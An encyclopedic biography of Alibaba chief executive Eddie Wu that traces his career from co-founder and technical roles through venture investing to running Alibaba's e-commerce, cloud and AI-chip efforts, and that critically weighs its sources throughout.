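# Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming): a career from Alibaba co-founder to chief executive

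## Education, the founding of Alibaba and the technical posts, 1996–2014

Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) is a programmer and business executive who has been chief executive of Alibaba Group since September 2023. Alibaba is a Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company based in Hangzhou. Its revenue in the year to 31 March 2026 was about 1.02 trillion yuan, according to 陈 (2026), in *阿里合伙人迭代*, an article on the company's annual report. Wu helped found Alibaba in 1999, held technical and advertising posts there until 2014, and started a venture capital firm in 2015. He was still Alibaba's chief executive in November 2026, when Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reported his remarks to investors about the company's AI chips. He also belongs to the Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers with the right to nominate most of the company's board. Since June 2026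 he has been directly in charge of the unit that builds Alibaba's AI models.

Alibaba's original business is running websites on which other people trade. Taobao opened in 2003 and mainly serves small sellers. Tmall followed in 2008 for brands and larger retailers, and Taobao's search results include goods from both sites. Many purchases go through Alipay, a payment service that Alibaba started in 2004 because buyers did not want to pay before inspecting the goods and sellers did not want to ship before they were sure of their money. Alipay holds the payment in the meantime. Alibaba gave up its ownership of Alipay, now part of Ant Group, in 2011 but continued to use it under contract. Alibaba Cloud started in 2009 to supply computing power to the shopping sites, and it also rents computing power to outside customers. This history comes from Alibaba's *Amendment No. 5 to Form F-1* (2014),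 a late draft of the prospectus for the company's New York listing. By then 279 million people a year were buying on its Chinese retail sites.

### China Pages and the eighteen founders

Wu graduated from the College of Information Engineering at Zhejiang University of Technology in June 1996, according to *Eddie Wu*, the biography on Alibaba's website. A fuller biography in Alibaba Health's *Annual Report 2015* (2015) adds that his degree was a bachelor's in computer science. Wu had become chairman of Alibaba Health, a Hong Kong-listed company controlled by Alibaba, two months before the report came out.

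Newspapers are the only sources for the next three years, which neither biography covers. Wu went to work for China Pages, also translated as China Yellow Pages, an online business directory founded by Jack Ma, a former teacher. Ma moved to Beijing in 1997, and Wu followed. There Wu managed the website of the Ministry of Foreign Trade and Economic Cooperation, according to New Straits Times' *A brief history of Alibaba founders* (2018).

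The best-known stories about this period appear in 重庆商报's *马云最信任的那个男人走向前台* (2023), a profile the Chongqing newspaper printed in the month Wu became chief executive. According to the profile, Ma advertised for a programmer in the *Qianjiang Evening News* when Wu had just left university and was worrying about finding a first job. Wu came to the interview with a floppy disk of small Java programs he had written, and Ma liked what he saw. The profile also traces Wu's lasting nickname, "Wu Ma" or "Mother Wu", to Beijing, where each staff dormitory had one person in charge whom the others jokingly called its mother.

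The newspaper published this some 27 years after the interview, cites no witness, and credits a magazine and a business website for its material, so the story may be true but is weakly supported. The account of his work in Beijing is slightly better supported because the New Straits Times reported the same details five years earlier, although both newspapers could have drawn on one older source.

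Ma's group returned to Hangzhou in 1999, and the founders met in his apartment in the Lakeside Gardens housing estate. 重庆商报 repeats a widely circulated story that Ma put in his own money first, then told the others to hand over everything they had except what they needed for food. He also told them not to borrow from relatives or friends, since the venture would very probably fail. Alibaba confirms the apartment and the year in its prospectus but does not mention the speech there. The company's first site, Alibaba.com, was in English and helped small Chinese exporters find buyers abroad. A Chinese-language wholesale site followed the same year.

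Alibaba counts eighteen founders, whom Chinese journalists call the Eighteen Arhats, after a group of the Buddha's disciples. They came from different lines of work. Lucy Peng had taught at a university for five years, Jin Jianhang had a degree in journalism, and James Sheng was a commercial designer whose firm had worked on the China Pages website. Joe Tsai, now Alibaba's chairman, was also a founder. Wu was the first programmer among them, according to the New Straits Times.

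Alibaba had eighteen founders, including Ma. Some biographies of Wu give nineteen, almost certainly because they count Ma in addition to the eighteen. 重庆商报, for example, says Ma gathered eighteen partners in his home, then places Tsai and Wu among eighteen partners "besides Ma", which makes nineteen people. Alibaba's prospectus describes "our 18 founders" meeting in the apartment and refers elsewhere to "Jack and our other founders", so the company includes Ma in the eighteen.

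The same newspaper profile calls Wu the youngest of the founders, which appears to be wrong. Alibaba Health's annual report gave his age as 40 in June 2015. Trudy Dai, another founder, was 37 in Alibaba's prospectus of August 2014, so she is at least a year younger than Wu. The profile also gives Wu's age as 47 in September 2023, but he would have been at least 48 according to the annual report. These discrepancies are small, but they are a reason for caution about other claims that rest on this profile alone.

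### The posts from 1999 to 2014

Wu's first title at Alibaba was technology director. The two official biographies agree on nearly every date after that but differ on some of his titles.

| From | Alibaba's biography | Alibaba Health's biography |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Technology director of Alibaba | Technology director of Alibaba's company in mainland China (September) |
| December 2004 | Chief technology officer of Alipay | Technology director of Alipay |
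| November 2005 | Business director of Alimama | "P4P business director" of Alibaba Group |
| December 2007 | General manager of Alimama | General manager of Alimama |
| September 2008 | Chief technology officer of Taobao | Chief technology officer of Taobao |
| June 2010 | No entry | Senior vice president of Alibaba Group |
| October 2011 | Head of search, advertising and mobile | Responsible for search, advertising and mobile |
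| May 2013 | No entry | Director of AutoNavi, a map company (to July 2014) |
| September 2014 | Special assistant to the chairman | Special assistant to the chairman |

The official biographies list where Wu worked and when, but contain almost nothing about what he built or decided in those posts. 重庆商报 credits him with putting together the technical architecture of the Alibaba site in the early years. He could well have done so, as he was both technology director and the first programmer, but the biographies do not describe that work.

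The difference in Wu's Alipay title probably comes from translation. The Chinese title in the newspaper profile, *jishu zongjian*, literally means technology director, but companies also use it for a chief technology officer. Either way, Wu held the senior technical job at Alipay in the year Alibaba set it up.

Alibaba's current wording of the November 2005 entry is harder to accept, because Alimama, its advertising platform, did not yet exist under that name. Alibaba (2007) announced the platform's official launch on 20 November 2007, after a trial version had opened on 10 August. The title in the 2015 annual report makes more sense. "P4P" stands for pay-for-performance, a form of advertising in which the advertiser pays only when somebody clicks. Wu therefore seems to have been running click-based advertising for the group two years before the Alimama brand appeared, and the company's website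 seems to use the later name for the earlier job.

Where that advertising ran can only be inferred. Alibaba had taken over Yahoo's Chinese search engine and portal in October 2005, one month before Wu's appointment. According to Alibaba Health's report, Wang Lei, the company's chief executive when it was published, managed a P4P project at Yahoo China from January 2006 and moved to Alimama's product department in June 2007. Wu may also have moved from Yahoo's search advertising to Alimama, but his own entry in the report lists only "Alibaba Group".

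重庆商报 goes further and calls Wu the creator of Alimama. He probably had a leading part in creating it, since he became its general manager in December 2007, within weeks of the launch, and had been in charge of related work for two years. The launch announcement quotes Jin Jianhang and does not mention Wu.

The claim that Wu was Taobao's technical director in 2003 is weaker. 重庆商报 reports that Ma picked seven people to start Taobao and put Wu in charge of the technical side, but neither official biography lists such a post. Alibaba Health's biography, which is detailed enough to include a seat on another company's board, lists nothing between the Alibaba post of 1999 and the Alipay post of December 2004. South China Morning Post credits the first version of the site to the programmer Cai Jingxian and two colleagues, who wrote it in a month, and reports that Cai alone looked after its search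 engine for nearly five years afterwards. Wu could still have supervised them, since he was Alibaba's technology director at the time. But the 2003 post remains unconfirmed, and his first documented job at Taobao is chief technology officer, from September 2008.

The profile's account of 2008 is also confused. In it, Taobao merged with Alibaba that September and Wu became a vice president of the combined company, but Taobao had already belonged to Alibaba for years. A merger of Taobao with Alimama would fit much better, because Wu moved from one to the other that month.

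### How Alimama makes money from a free marketplace

Alimama launched as an exchange where the owners of small websites and blogs could sell advertising space. After the hundred-day trial, Alibaba reported that it had more than 150,000 small and medium-sized publishers. The more important change was that Alibaba began selling advertising on Taobao in 2007 to the site's sellers, who had used it for free since 2003. By the time of the listing, Alimama was the system through which merchants on Taobao and Tmall paid to put their products in front of shoppers.

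The central product is an auction for search terms. Suppose that three merchants sell rain boots on Taobao, and that the results page for "rain boots" has room for two paid listings. The first merchant offers 2 yuan for each click, the second 1.50 yuan and the third 0.80 yuan. The two higher bidders get the paid places. If 100 shoppers click on the first listing and 60 on the second, and each merchant pays its own bid, Alimama collects 200 yuan from one and 90 yuan from the other. The third merchant pays nothing and can still appear among the ordinary results. (A real auction may charge a winner less than its bid. The simpler rule is enough to show where the money comes from.)

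A bid of 2 yuan makes sense only if the average click earns the merchant at least that much. If five of the 100 visitors buy a pair, and the merchant makes 60 yuan on each pair before advertising, the clicks bring in 300 yuan and cost 200. If the profit were only 30 yuan a pair, they would bring in 150 yuan, and the merchant would have to bid less or drop out. Alibaba told investors that this is why it earns more from a given value of sales in clothing than in consumer electronics, where merchants' margins are lower.

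Merchants could also bid for banner positions, usually at a price per thousand views, or pay a commission to outside websites that sent them buyers. Sellers on Tmall paid Alibaba a further commission on sales, typically between 0.3% and 5% depending on the type of goods. Taobao's sellers paid no sales commission, so advertising was the main way Alibaba made money from Taobao.

Wu took over search, advertising and mobile about halfway through the fiscal year to March 2012. Revenue from Alibaba's Chinese retail sites rose from 13.4 billion yuan that year to 42.8 billion yuan two years later, when it made up 81.6% of the company's total revenue. Sales on the sites grew more slowly, so Alibaba's revenue from them rose from about 2.0% of the value of those sales to about 2.6%. Better advertising may explain part of that rise, but another part must come from Tmall, whose merchants pay commission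 as well as advertising fees and whose share of sales grew from roughly 17% to 30% over the same two years.

### Mobile Taobao and the acquisitions

Wu took charge of the mobile business in October 2011, when it was still tiny. In the quarter that had just ended, purchases on phones and other mobile devices made up 1.7% of sales on Alibaba's Chinese retail sites. 重庆商报 credits him with seeing the importance of phones early. It dates the first internal test of a mobile Taobao to 2008, with versions for several kinds of phone following over the next three years. Alibaba says it launched the Mobile Taobao app in 2010. Both dates could be right, since a test can come well before a launch, but no other source supports the story of Wu's foresight.

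The app became the most popular shopping app in China in August 2012 and remained so until the listing. The prospectus also shows how much of the trade moved to mobile devices each quarter and how much Alibaba earned from it.

| Quarter ending | Mobile share of sales | Revenue as a share of mobile sales | Revenue as a share of all sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 4.6% | 0.44% | 2.40% |
| June 2013 | 12.0% | 0.58% | 2.51% |
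| December 2013 | 19.7% | 1.12% | 3.05% |
| June 2014 | 32.8% | 1.49% | 2.52% |

Within two years mobile shopping went from less than a twentieth of sales to almost a third. This was a problem for the advertising business. In the June 2014 quarter Alibaba earned about 1.50 yuan on every 100 yuan of goods bought through mobile devices, compared with about 3 yuan on computers. When a customer switched from a computer to a phone and bought the same things, the company's income from those purchases fell by about half. The gap had been far wider before. At first Alibaba had earned little from mobile sales beyond commissions, and its income per yuan of mobile sales began to climb steeply only in the last quarter of 2013, after it had introduced its advertising products on mobile. In August 2014 Alibaba still listed a possible failure to earn money from mobile traffic among the main risks for investors.

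Wu was responsible for search, advertising and mobile, so the problem was part of his job. It is impossible to tell from the published figures how much of the solution was his own work. Alibaba ran the whole group to a single profit-and-loss account and deliberately set no revenue or profit targets for individual units or managers, so no separate accounts exist for the businesses under him. He was not one of the twelve executive officers listed in the prospectus. The chief technology officer was Wang Jian, and the chief operating officer was Daniel Zhang, whom Wu succeeded as chief executive in 2023.

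During these years Alibaba was also buying mobile companies, and 重庆商报 reports that Wu had a part in three of the purchases: AutoNavi, which makes digital maps; UCWeb, which makes a mobile browser; and Umeng, which supplies data about the use of mobile apps. Only his connection with AutoNavi is officially confirmed. According to Alibaba Health, he was a director of AutoNavi from May 2013 to July 2014. His term began in the month Alibaba paid 294 million dollars for about 28% of the company and ended in the month it completed the purchase of the rest for roughly 1.03 billion dollars. His board seat does not prove that he negotiated either deal.

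Alibaba acquired UCWeb in a similar way. It built up a 66% stake over several rounds of investment, ending in April 2014, and bought out the other shareholders that June for shares and $458 million in cash. The newspaper profile is the only evidence that Wu had a role in the UCWeb and Umeng deals, though the head of Alibaba's mobile business could be expected to have one.

In September 2014, when Alibaba's shares began trading in New York, Wu became special assistant to Jack Ma, then the chairman. Neither official biography gives an end date for his responsibility for search, advertising and mobile, so the new role may have replaced that job or overlapped with it. In its first results after the listing, Alibaba (2014) reported that mobile purchases had reached 35.8% of sales on its Chinese retail sites in the September quarter.

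## Venture investor and return as chief executive, 2014–2023

Wu remained special assistant to Alibaba's chairman until September 2019. During those five years he also became chairman of Alibaba Health and started a venture capital firm. His official biographies do not describe what he did as special assistant. The job ended in the year Daniel Zhang took over from Jack Ma as chairman, so it was probably tied to Ma personally.

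Wu stepped back from managing Alibaba's businesses in these years but kept a senior title. He was still special assistant to Alibaba's chairman in May 2018, and he stayed in the Alibaba Partnership. Alibaba Group's *Fiscal Year 2022 Annual Report* (2022) lists him among 29 partners as a senior vice president, without naming any business that he ran. Some press accounts nonetheless treat these years as a departure from the company. *Fund focus tapping the Alibaba talent seam*, published in the private equity journal AVCJ in May 2018, says Wu left after two decades, but Alibaba was only 16 years old when he founded his firm.

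### Alibaba Health

Wu was chairman of Alibaba Health from 17 April 2015 to 16 March 2020 and stayed on its board until 13 October 2021, according to Webb-site's *Alibaba Health Information Technology Limited*, a list of the company's directors. As non-executive chairman, he led the board but did not manage the company day to day. His predecessor, Wang Jian, had also been chief executive, a job the company gave to Wang Lei when Wu took over as chairman.

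Alibaba Health was tiny at the time, with revenue of HK$37.2 million and a loss of HK$101.5 million in the year to 31 March 2015. All of the revenue came from an electronic system for tracking products, mainly drugs. Regulators used it to trace and recall products, manufacturers to follow their goods, and consumers to check that their purchases were genuine. The company was also spending heavily on an app that connected customers with pharmacies, and had signed up more than 300 pharmacy operators with over 20,000 shops between them. The financial year ended 17 days before Wu became chairman, so these results do not reflect his performance. In his first statement to shareholders, he described a plan to link hospitals, insurers, drug makers and distributors in one network, and warned of a "relatively complicated policy environment".

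Xia (2020) reported in *Alibaba Health Elects Zhu Shunyan as New Chair, CEO and Executive Director* that by March 2020 the company's main business was selling medicines and providing healthcare online. The business therefore changed a good deal while Wu was chairman, but because his role was non-executive, it is hard to say how much of the change was his doing. His successor, Zhu Shunyan, who had joined Alibaba through its purchase of UCWeb, became both chairman and chief executive.

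### Vision Plus Capital

A venture capital firm raises money from investors and buys stakes in young private companies, hoping to sell the stakes later at a profit. Each fund's general partner chooses the investments and usually receives a share of the profits. The limited partners supply most of the money.

Wu founded Vision Plus Capital in August 2015 with Archer Chen, who had worked on Taobao, and three people from investment firms. Like Alibaba, the firm is based in Hangzhou. It raised $250 million in 2015 and another $500 million in 2018, according to AVCJ's *Vision Plus raises USD500m for China VC funds*. Half of the 2018 money went into a US dollar fund and half into a yuan fund.

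By May 2018 the firm had invested in about 50 companies. The best documented success was Tantan, a dating app. Vision Plus co-led two of its funding rounds, and Momo, a US-listed company, bought the whole business in early 2018 for $735 million. Vision Plus's share of the proceeds is not public. The firm had also backed the online grocer Miss Fresh, the home automation company Rokid and the bike-sharing company Ofo. All three went on to raise much larger sums, more than $2.5 billion in Ofo's case. The later fundraising shows demand from other investors, but whether Vision Plus made money would depend on the price at which it sold its shares.

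More than ten of the firm's roughly 50 portfolio companies had founders who used to work at Alibaba. James Wang, one of the firm's founders, told AVCJ that being close to Alibaba's headquarters helped the firm find out quickly who had left to start a business. It could then ask their former managers what they were like. Another partner, Yiran Liu, said many of the entrepreneurs were ex-colleagues of Wu. The firm waited until teams had left Alibaba and did not try to lure them away.

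The firm has grown since then, and Alibaba Group reported in its May 2026 annual filing that Vision Plus funds had invested in over 150 companies. The firm's interests have also become more industrial. In 2018 it was looking at consumer internet companies, digital healthcare and advanced computing. The 2026 filing still lists healthcare, along with advanced hardware, automated manufacturing, industrial software and companies expanding abroad.

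#### Alibaba's money in Wu's funds

In 2018 AVCJ reported that Vision Plus was said to have no formal corporate ties to Alibaba. AVCJ also mentioned an unnamed technology company as the main investor in Vision Plus's funds. That company could have been Alibaba, but nothing confirms it.

After Wu became chief executive, Alibaba Group disclosed in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) that it had committed about $240 million to certain Vision Plus funds. A commitment is the most an investor agrees to supply when a fund asks for money, so Alibaba may have paid less. The corresponding part of the previous year's report did not mention Vision Plus, probably because Wu had not yet joined the board, so the omission does not prove that the investment was new.

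The 2026 filing gives the commitment as about $170 million plus 500 million yuan. At the exchange rate used elsewhere in the filing, about 6.9 yuan to the dollar, the yuan part is worth roughly $72 million, for a total of about $242 million. Alibaba therefore seems to have kept its commitment almost the same and begun listing the yuan part separately.

Wu still has a personal interest in the firm. According to both reports, he holds interests in the general partners of several funds and in some of the firm's management companies, and he has committed or expects to commit his own money. This creates a possible conflict of interest. If a Vision Plus fund owns part of a start-up and Alibaba then invests in it at a higher price, the fund's stake becomes more valuable, and Wu may gain while running the company that paid that price. Alibaba confirms that it has invested alongside the funds and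 in other companies they partly own. It does not disclose the size of Wu's interests or the terms of individual deals, so outsiders cannot judge whether he has gained in this way.

Another possible conflict of interest is that Vision Plus may invest in companies that compete with Alibaba. One of the firm's larger holdings is in Dora Inc., an e-commerce platform focused on the Middle East. Alibaba named Dora in a 2026 disclosure under a Hong Kong listing rule, and said that neither Wu nor Vision Plus takes part in running it. Alibaba believes that Wu's interests in the funds do not compete materially with its main businesses.

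### The succession of 2023

Wu returned to a leading post at Alibaba during the largest reorganisation in the company's history. Technology Magazine's *Executive profile* reports that Alibaba announced in late March 2023 that it would split into six business groups. Its Chinese shopping sites, cloud computing, logistics and international commerce would each become a separate group. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Tech giant Alibaba names new CEO and chairman amid China's economic slowdown* (2023), each of the six would have its own chief executive and board, and Alibaba wanted the new structure to make it "more nimble".

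Alibaba had reason to want a change, as its revenue had grown by less than 10% for three quarters in a row. Jane Zhang (2023) reported for Bloomberg in *Alibaba elevates Brooklyn Nets owner Joseph Tsai to chairman, names new CEO* that PDD and ByteDance were weakening its main shopping business, while state-backed companies were taking market share from its cloud business. Chinese regulators had also imposed a record fine on Alibaba for monopolistic behaviour.

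In May 2023 Wu became chairman of Taobao and Tmall Group, the unit that runs Alibaba's Chinese shopping sites. On 20 June Alibaba Group (2023) announced that he would succeed Daniel Zhang as chief executive of the whole company and take his seat on the board. Joseph Tsai would replace Zhang as chairman, and both changes would take effect on 10 September. Zhang would keep the cloud business, which Alibaba planned to turn into an independent company. He said he was stepping down from the group because that work was important.

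On 10 September, Alibaba Group (2023) informed the Hong Kong stock exchange that Tsai and Wu had taken up their posts and that Wu would also replace Daniel Zhang at the cloud business, which had not been part of the original handover plan.

| Post | Before 10 September | Plan announced on 20 June | From 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman of Alibaba | Daniel Zhang | Joseph Tsai | Joseph Tsai |
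| Chief executive of Alibaba | Daniel Zhang | Eddie Wu | Eddie Wu |
| Chairman and chief executive of the cloud business | Daniel Zhang | Daniel Zhang | Eddie Wu (acting) |
| Chairman of Taobao and Tmall Group | Eddie Wu | Eddie Wu | Eddie Wu |

Alibaba thanked Daniel Zhang for 16 years of work but gave no reason for his exit. In June, less than three months before Zhang left, Tsai had said there was "no better leader" for the cloud business, and Zhang had said he was committed to it. The change surprised many people because the cloud business was aiming to go public by May 2024, according to *New Alibaba Group CEO lays out strategic priorities for staff*, a Reuters report in Malay Mail. Alibaba said in September that it still intended to separate the business under a new management team, but it later abandoned the plan.

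The immediate result was to concentrate power in Wu's hands. He ran the whole company, chaired its largest business, Chinese e-commerce, and temporarily ran the second largest, although the six-unit plan was supposed to give each business its own leader.

### Why Alibaba chose Wu

In the June announcement, Tsai credited Wu with helping to design Alibaba's technology as chief technology officer of Taobao and Alipay, leading the creation of the system that earns money from Taobao and Tmall, and driving the launch of the Mobile Taobao app. Tsai was a founder and put his name to these claims, which makes him a better source than the newspaper profile that called Wu the creator of Alimama. But he was introducing a new chief executive to investors, so he had reason to be generous.

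Alibaba launched the app before Wu took over the group's mobile business. Tsai's claim about it could still be correct, because Wu was Taobao's chief technology officer at the time and could have pushed for the app from that post. All the achievements Tsai listed were about nine years old or older. Tsai did not mention Wu's record at Vision Plus or Alibaba Health, although he had sat on Alibaba Health's board under Wu from September 2015 to December 2017.

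Press accounts put more weight on Wu's closeness to Ma. The headline of the Chongqing newspaper's profile called him the man Ma trusted most, but the profile cited no witness. Malay Mail described him as a long-time lieutenant of Ma, also without a source. Kenny Wen, an investment strategist at KGI Asia, told Bloomberg that the new chairman and chief executive were "the closest to Jack Ma" among the founders, and that he did not expect a big change of strategy. Wen was an outside analyst giving his interpretation, and did not claim to know how Alibaba had made the decision.

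Wu spent five years as special assistant to the chairman, most or all of them under Ma, which is good evidence that the two men were close. Ma may also have been able to influence the choice through the Alibaba Partnership's right to nominate directors, since he was one of the five members of its committee in 2022. None of these sources reports that he used this position to choose Wu.

A third explanation is that Alibaba wanted its founders back because competitors were gaining on it. Daniel Zhang had joined the company only in 2007. Willer Chen, an analyst at Forsyth Barr Asia, told Bloomberg that the change brought "old Alibaba management back to the stage again", and doubted whether this was good for a company that needed new sources of growth. Chen did not attribute the founders' return to competition. The timing supports that explanation, but Alibaba cited only the needs of the cloud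 business in its announcement. Li Chengdong, who founded the Beijing think tank Dolphin, suggested that Tsai's appointment would help Alibaba talk to Wall Street. That may explain the choice of chairman, but it does not apply to Wu.

These explanations are compatible. If Alibaba wanted a founder, it had few candidates. Only six of the 29 partners listed in 2022 had joined in 1999, including Ma, Tsai and Wu. The other three were Trudy Dai, who then ran the Chinese e-commerce business; Jane Jiang, a senior personnel manager; and Lucy Peng, whose only listed position was in the Partnership. Of the six, only Wu had a long career in engineering, so Tsai's argument gives a convincing reason to prefer him to the other founders. It is still an inference that Alibaba wanted a founder at all, or that Ma played any part.

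### The first letter to staff

Wu wrote to Alibaba's employees on 12 September, his third day as chief executive. In the letter, which Reuters and Bloomberg both saw, he named two priorities, "user first" and "AI-driven". Alibaba would "reshape our business priorities" around them, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Will Focus on AI and Users in Business Revamp, CEO Says* (2023), which carried the Bloomberg report. He expected AI to cause more change than anything else over the next ten years, in every industry, and warned that Alibaba would lose its place if it failed to keep up. His temporary post in the cloud business made him directly responsible for part of this work, because that business included Alibaba's AI model, then called Tongyi Qianwen.

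Wu also chose three areas for Alibaba to focus on: internet platforms built on technology, technology businesses built on AI, and a global commerce network. *Alibaba’s CEO Eddie Wu Places Strategic Bets* (2023), an article on Alibaba's news site Alizila, presents them as priorities for all the operating businesses. The areas are broad enough to include most of what Alibaba already did. The shopping sites fit the first area, the cloud business fits the second, and the international shopping sites fit the third.

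Wu wrote that people born after 1985 should form the core of the teams managing Alibaba's businesses within four years. He wanted the company to keep the attitude of a start-up and "not get stuck in our old ways". The oldest people in this group were 37 at the time, at least eleven years younger than Wu. The Partnership is not the same as the management teams, but its membership suggests how large a change this would be. The youngest of the 29 partners listed in 2022 was 40, too old to qualify.

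## Running e-commerce and Alibaba Cloud, 2023–2026

On 20 December 2023, three months after becoming Alibaba's chief executive, Wu also became chief executive of Taobao and Tmall Group. He had chaired the unit since May, while Trudy Dai managed it day to day. Dai moved to work on setting up an asset management company for the group. Wu already headed the cloud business, so he now directly ran Alibaba's two main businesses.

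### Taobao and Tmall

Alibaba was losing shoppers to cheaper competitors. PDD, which owns the discount shopping site Pinduoduo and its overseas counterpart Temu, had just reported 94% revenue growth in a year (Lim, 2023, *Alibaba is replacing its e-commerce head*). PDD's shares had risen by more than 75% that year, while Alibaba's had fallen by 18%. On Alibaba's internal forum, Jack Ma had congratulated PDD and called on staff to help Alibaba "correct its course". In a letter to employees, Joe Tsai asked for a "brand-new strategy" and said that putting Wu in charge of both businesses would ensure "total focus" on them. The chief executive of JD.com, another competitor, had taken charge of its retail division a month earlier.

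In September 2024, while Wu ran the unit, Taobao and Tmall began charging merchants a service fee of 0.6% on completed sales, with refunds for the smallest sellers. Taobao's sellers had previously paid no commission, so Alibaba now earned money from their sales even when they bought no advertising.

Wu managed Taobao and Tmall directly for about eleven months, until November 2024, when Alibaba combined them with its international shopping sites under Jiang Fan, who had been running the international business. Later e-commerce results reflect Jiang's management as well as Wu's decisions as head of the whole company.

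The most expensive of those later decisions was to expand in quick commerce, the delivery of meals, groceries and other goods in about half an hour. Alibaba spent 35 billion yuan competing in food delivery in the September 2025 quarter alone, according to *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026). In their 2026 letter to shareholders, quoted by 陈, Wu and Tsai defended the expansion by saying that consumers now regarded 30-minute delivery as normal. Wu Zeming, the group's chief technology officer, led the expansion as head of Taobao's quick delivery service.

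The spending brought more people to the Taobao app but had only a modest effect on customer management revenue, which comes from Alibaba's older business of selling advertising and other services to merchants. This revenue grew by 10% in the September 2025 quarter, according to Alibaba Group. A year later it fell by 5%, partly because Alibaba had begun deducting the cost of a marketing programme from it. Without that deduction it would have grown by 1%, according to 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*. 阿里巴巴's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026) shows the same underlying growth of 1% in the previous quarter, which the company attributed to slower sales on its sites.

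The e-commerce group's adjusted operating profit rose by 243% in the September 2026 quarter, mainly because quick commerce lost far less money than in the year before. Quick commerce revenue still grew by 22%, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026). But Alibaba chose to take on the earlier losses while Wu was chief executive, so much of the increase is a recovery from its own spending.

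### The cancelled cloud spin-off

In November 2023, two months after Wu took charge of the cloud business, Alibaba abandoned its plan to make it an independent company. It blamed US restrictions on advanced chip exports. According to Lim, Alibaba said the expanded restrictions would affect the cloud unit's ability to offer services and fulfil existing contracts. New investors would therefore have been buying a company that might not be able to get its most important equipment.

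The cancellation also meant that the cloud business could draw on the profits of Taobao and Tmall to pay for new data centres. As an independent company, it would have had to use its own income or raise money from outside. Alibaba did not give this as its reason, but a month later Tsai promised "significant and sustained investment" in both cloud and e-commerce.

Wu made the public cloud, standard computing services that many customers share, the priority. He cut back on custom projects for single clients, which brought in revenue but little profit. This held down growth at first because project revenue fell before public cloud sales had grown enough to replace it.

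Alibaba's results show how growth changed in selected quarters.

| Quarter ending | Cloud revenue compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | +2% |
| September 2024 | +7% |
| September 2025 | +34% |
| December 2025 | +36% |
| June 2026 | +45% |
| September 2026 | +53% |

The September 2025 figure comes from Alibaba (2025) and the December figure from Alibaba (2026). Since the June 2026 quarter, Alibaba has reported its cloud business together with its chip unit, T-Head, so the last two figures cover a slightly wider business. The combined segment had revenue of 60.97 billion yuan in the September 2026 quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026).

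Part of this revenue comes from inside Alibaba, whose AI laboratory rents computing power from the cloud business to train and run its models. Sales to outside customers are therefore a better test of demand, and they grew faster, by 64%. AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan, or 29% of the segment's revenue. Their sales had at least doubled year on year for thirteen quarters in a row.

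Counting back thirteen quarters puts the start of the AI growth in July–September 2023. Wu became chief executive on 10 September, 20 days before that quarter ended, so the growth began before he could have had much effect on it. The worldwide demand for AI that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more likely cause. Wu's decisions to keep the cloud business, cut the custom projects and invest heavily came before the fastest growth and probably helped Alibaba meet the demand. But the results don't show how much of the growth was due to him rather than to the AI boom or to the engineers and managers who built and sold the services.

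It is also unclear whether Wu still formally heads Alibaba Cloud. He became its acting head in September 2023, and Tsai's letter that December referred to his "leadership" of the unit. In the June 2026 results, Alibaba (2026) identified him only as chief executive of Alibaba Group, which leaves open whether he holds a separate cloud title. He still presents the cloud business's targets to investors.

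### Data centres and chips

In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. This was more than it had spent on such infrastructure in the previous ten years, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). The plan averages about 127 billion yuan a year, while the earlier spending must have averaged less than 38 billion. Most of those ten years came before Wu became chief executive.

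Alibaba's capital expenditure, its spending on lasting assets such as buildings and servers, has since risen above the planned rate. The company spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025. A year later, its total capital expenditure reached almost that amount in two quarters, at 67.8 billion yuan in the June 2026 quarter and 50.5 billion in the September quarter. Alibaba had warned in November 2025 that it might exceed its planned 380 billion yuan, according to Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q2 2026 earnings summary*.

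Alibaba told investors that chip components had become more expensive, so part of the increase in spending did not buy extra computing power. The company was also buying more general-purpose processors for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and need these processors alongside specialised AI chips. Spending on this scale is not unusual among Chinese technology companies. Tencent spent 65.1 billion yuan in the September 2026 quarter, more than Alibaba.

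Alibaba aims to have more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. Data centre companies often measure a site's size by the electricity it can draw, because power limits how many chips it can run. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

To fill these buildings despite the export controls, Alibaba increasingly relies on T-Head, which designs AI chips, general-purpose processors, and chips for storage and networking. In August 2026 it introduced a "supernode", a group of its Zhenwu M890 chips linked closely enough to work like one large computer. The system can run models with more than two trillion parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The next chip, the V900, has three times the computing power of the M890. Alibaba plans to begin mass production in the first quarter of 2027 and to offer large V900 systems commercially in the second quarter.

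Chinese AI companies have usually trained their models on foreign chips and used domestic ones only for inference, or answering users' requests. Training is harder because thousands of chips may have to work together for weeks. Wu told investors in November 2026 that Alibaba was already using its own chips to train the next generation of its Qwen models. He expected the chips to be able to handle training at the largest scale by the first quarter of 2027, according to Yicai Global. He said T-Head would probably supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. For inference, Alibaba would also buy chips from other Chinese producers.

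If the plan works, Alibaba will depend less on US policy and keep more of the profit that now goes to chip suppliers. Wu expects cloud and AI profit margins to improve significantly by 2028. So far the evidence is mostly his own account, because the V900 is not yet in production and the models that Alibaba is training on T-Head chips have not been released.

### Why profit tripled while cash ran out

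Alibaba's net profit for the September 2026 quarter was 64.5 billion yuan, a little over three times the figure a year earlier. In the same quarter, it had a free cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan, meaning that its operations did not bring in enough cash to cover its capital expenditure and it had to draw on savings or raise money.

Two accounting rules explain the difference. First, a company can record a profit when its investments rise in value, even if it has not sold them. Second, it spreads the cost of a server over the years of use instead of deducting the full price from profit at purchase. For example, a company's shareholdings might rise in value by 30 billion yuan in a year when it spends 50 billion on servers that will last five years. With no other income or costs, it would record a gain of 30 billion and a server cost of 10 billion, for a profit of 20 billion, while its bank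 balance fell by 50 billion.

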